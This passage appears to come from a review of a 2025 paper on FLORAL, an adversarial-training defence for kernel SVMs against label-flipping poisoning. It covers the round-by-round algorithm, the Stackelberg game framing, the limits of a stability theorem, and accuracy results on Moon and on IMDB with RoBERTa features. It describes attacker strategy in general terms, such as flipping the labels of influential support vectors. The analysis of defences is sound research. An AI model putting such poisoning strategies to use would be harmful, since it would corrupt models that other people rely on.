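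Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, use a label-flipping game to train a more robust kernel SVM. Their method, FLORAL, works with the weights aᵢ = Csᵢ, which measure how strongly each training point influences the classifier. Every round has three moves:

1. The learner reveals its current weights.
2. A simulated attacker takes the B points with the largest weights and flips the labels of k of them, chosen at random.
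3. The learner takes one gradient step on the SVM objective with the flipped labels.

The step changes each weight aᵢ to aᵢ + h(1 − mᵢ), where h is the step size and mᵢ is the margin under the flipped labels, computed without the offset. A point gains weight if its margin is below 1 and loses weight if its margin is above 1. The learner then moves to the nearest weights that lie between 0 and C and satisfy Σ ỹᵢaᵢ = 0, a condition that comes from the offset. The next round starts from the original labels, so the flips do not accumulate.

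FLORAL models label flipping as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The attacker maximises the total weight of the points it flips, while the learner minimises the SVM objective. The game is not zero-sum, unlike the 2017 game, in which both players compete over the training loss. The minimax theorem therefore does not apply, so the game gives no upper bound on the harm a real attacker could do.

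Bal and colleagues reject the zero-sum version partly because the hinge loss is only a proxy for the error rate, so maximising it is not an attacker's goal. The failed minimax attacks on Enron support this. They also argue that a loss-maximising attacker would flip points far from the boundary, which are easy to spot and do less damage than flipped support vectors. The evidence for this second argument is weaker, because flipping the furthest points first was often effective in the 2012 experiments, and Bal and colleagues themselves flip distant points to poison one of their test datasets.

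Their stability theorem shows that if the learner starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps, its weights stay close to the equilibrium and converge to it. The proof relies on the attacker flipping the same labels whenever the weights are near the equilibrium, but the random choice in the second move does not guarantee this. The theorem also does not bound the test error or the number of flips the classifier can withstand.

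The evidence for robustness is therefore experimental. The table shows final accuracy on correctly labelled test data after training on data that already contained flipped labels. Moon is a synthetic two-dimensional dataset. For the IMDB film reviews, the neural network is the language model RoBERTa, and both SVMs use features taken from it.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | Neural network |
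|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| Moon | 15% | 91.7% | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Moon | 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 64.7% |
| IMDB | 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| IMDB | 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| IMDB | 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.2% |

FLORAL can help with labels that were wrong from the start, because the simulated attacker sometimes flips them back. Bal and colleagues estimate that it corrects 25–35% of them. On Moon, FLORAL outperforms an ordinary SVM by up to nine percentage points. On IMDB, it far outperforms RoBERTa when 40% of the labels are wrong, but most of that lead comes from putting an SVM on top of RoBERTa's features. The adversarial training adds about half a percentage point.
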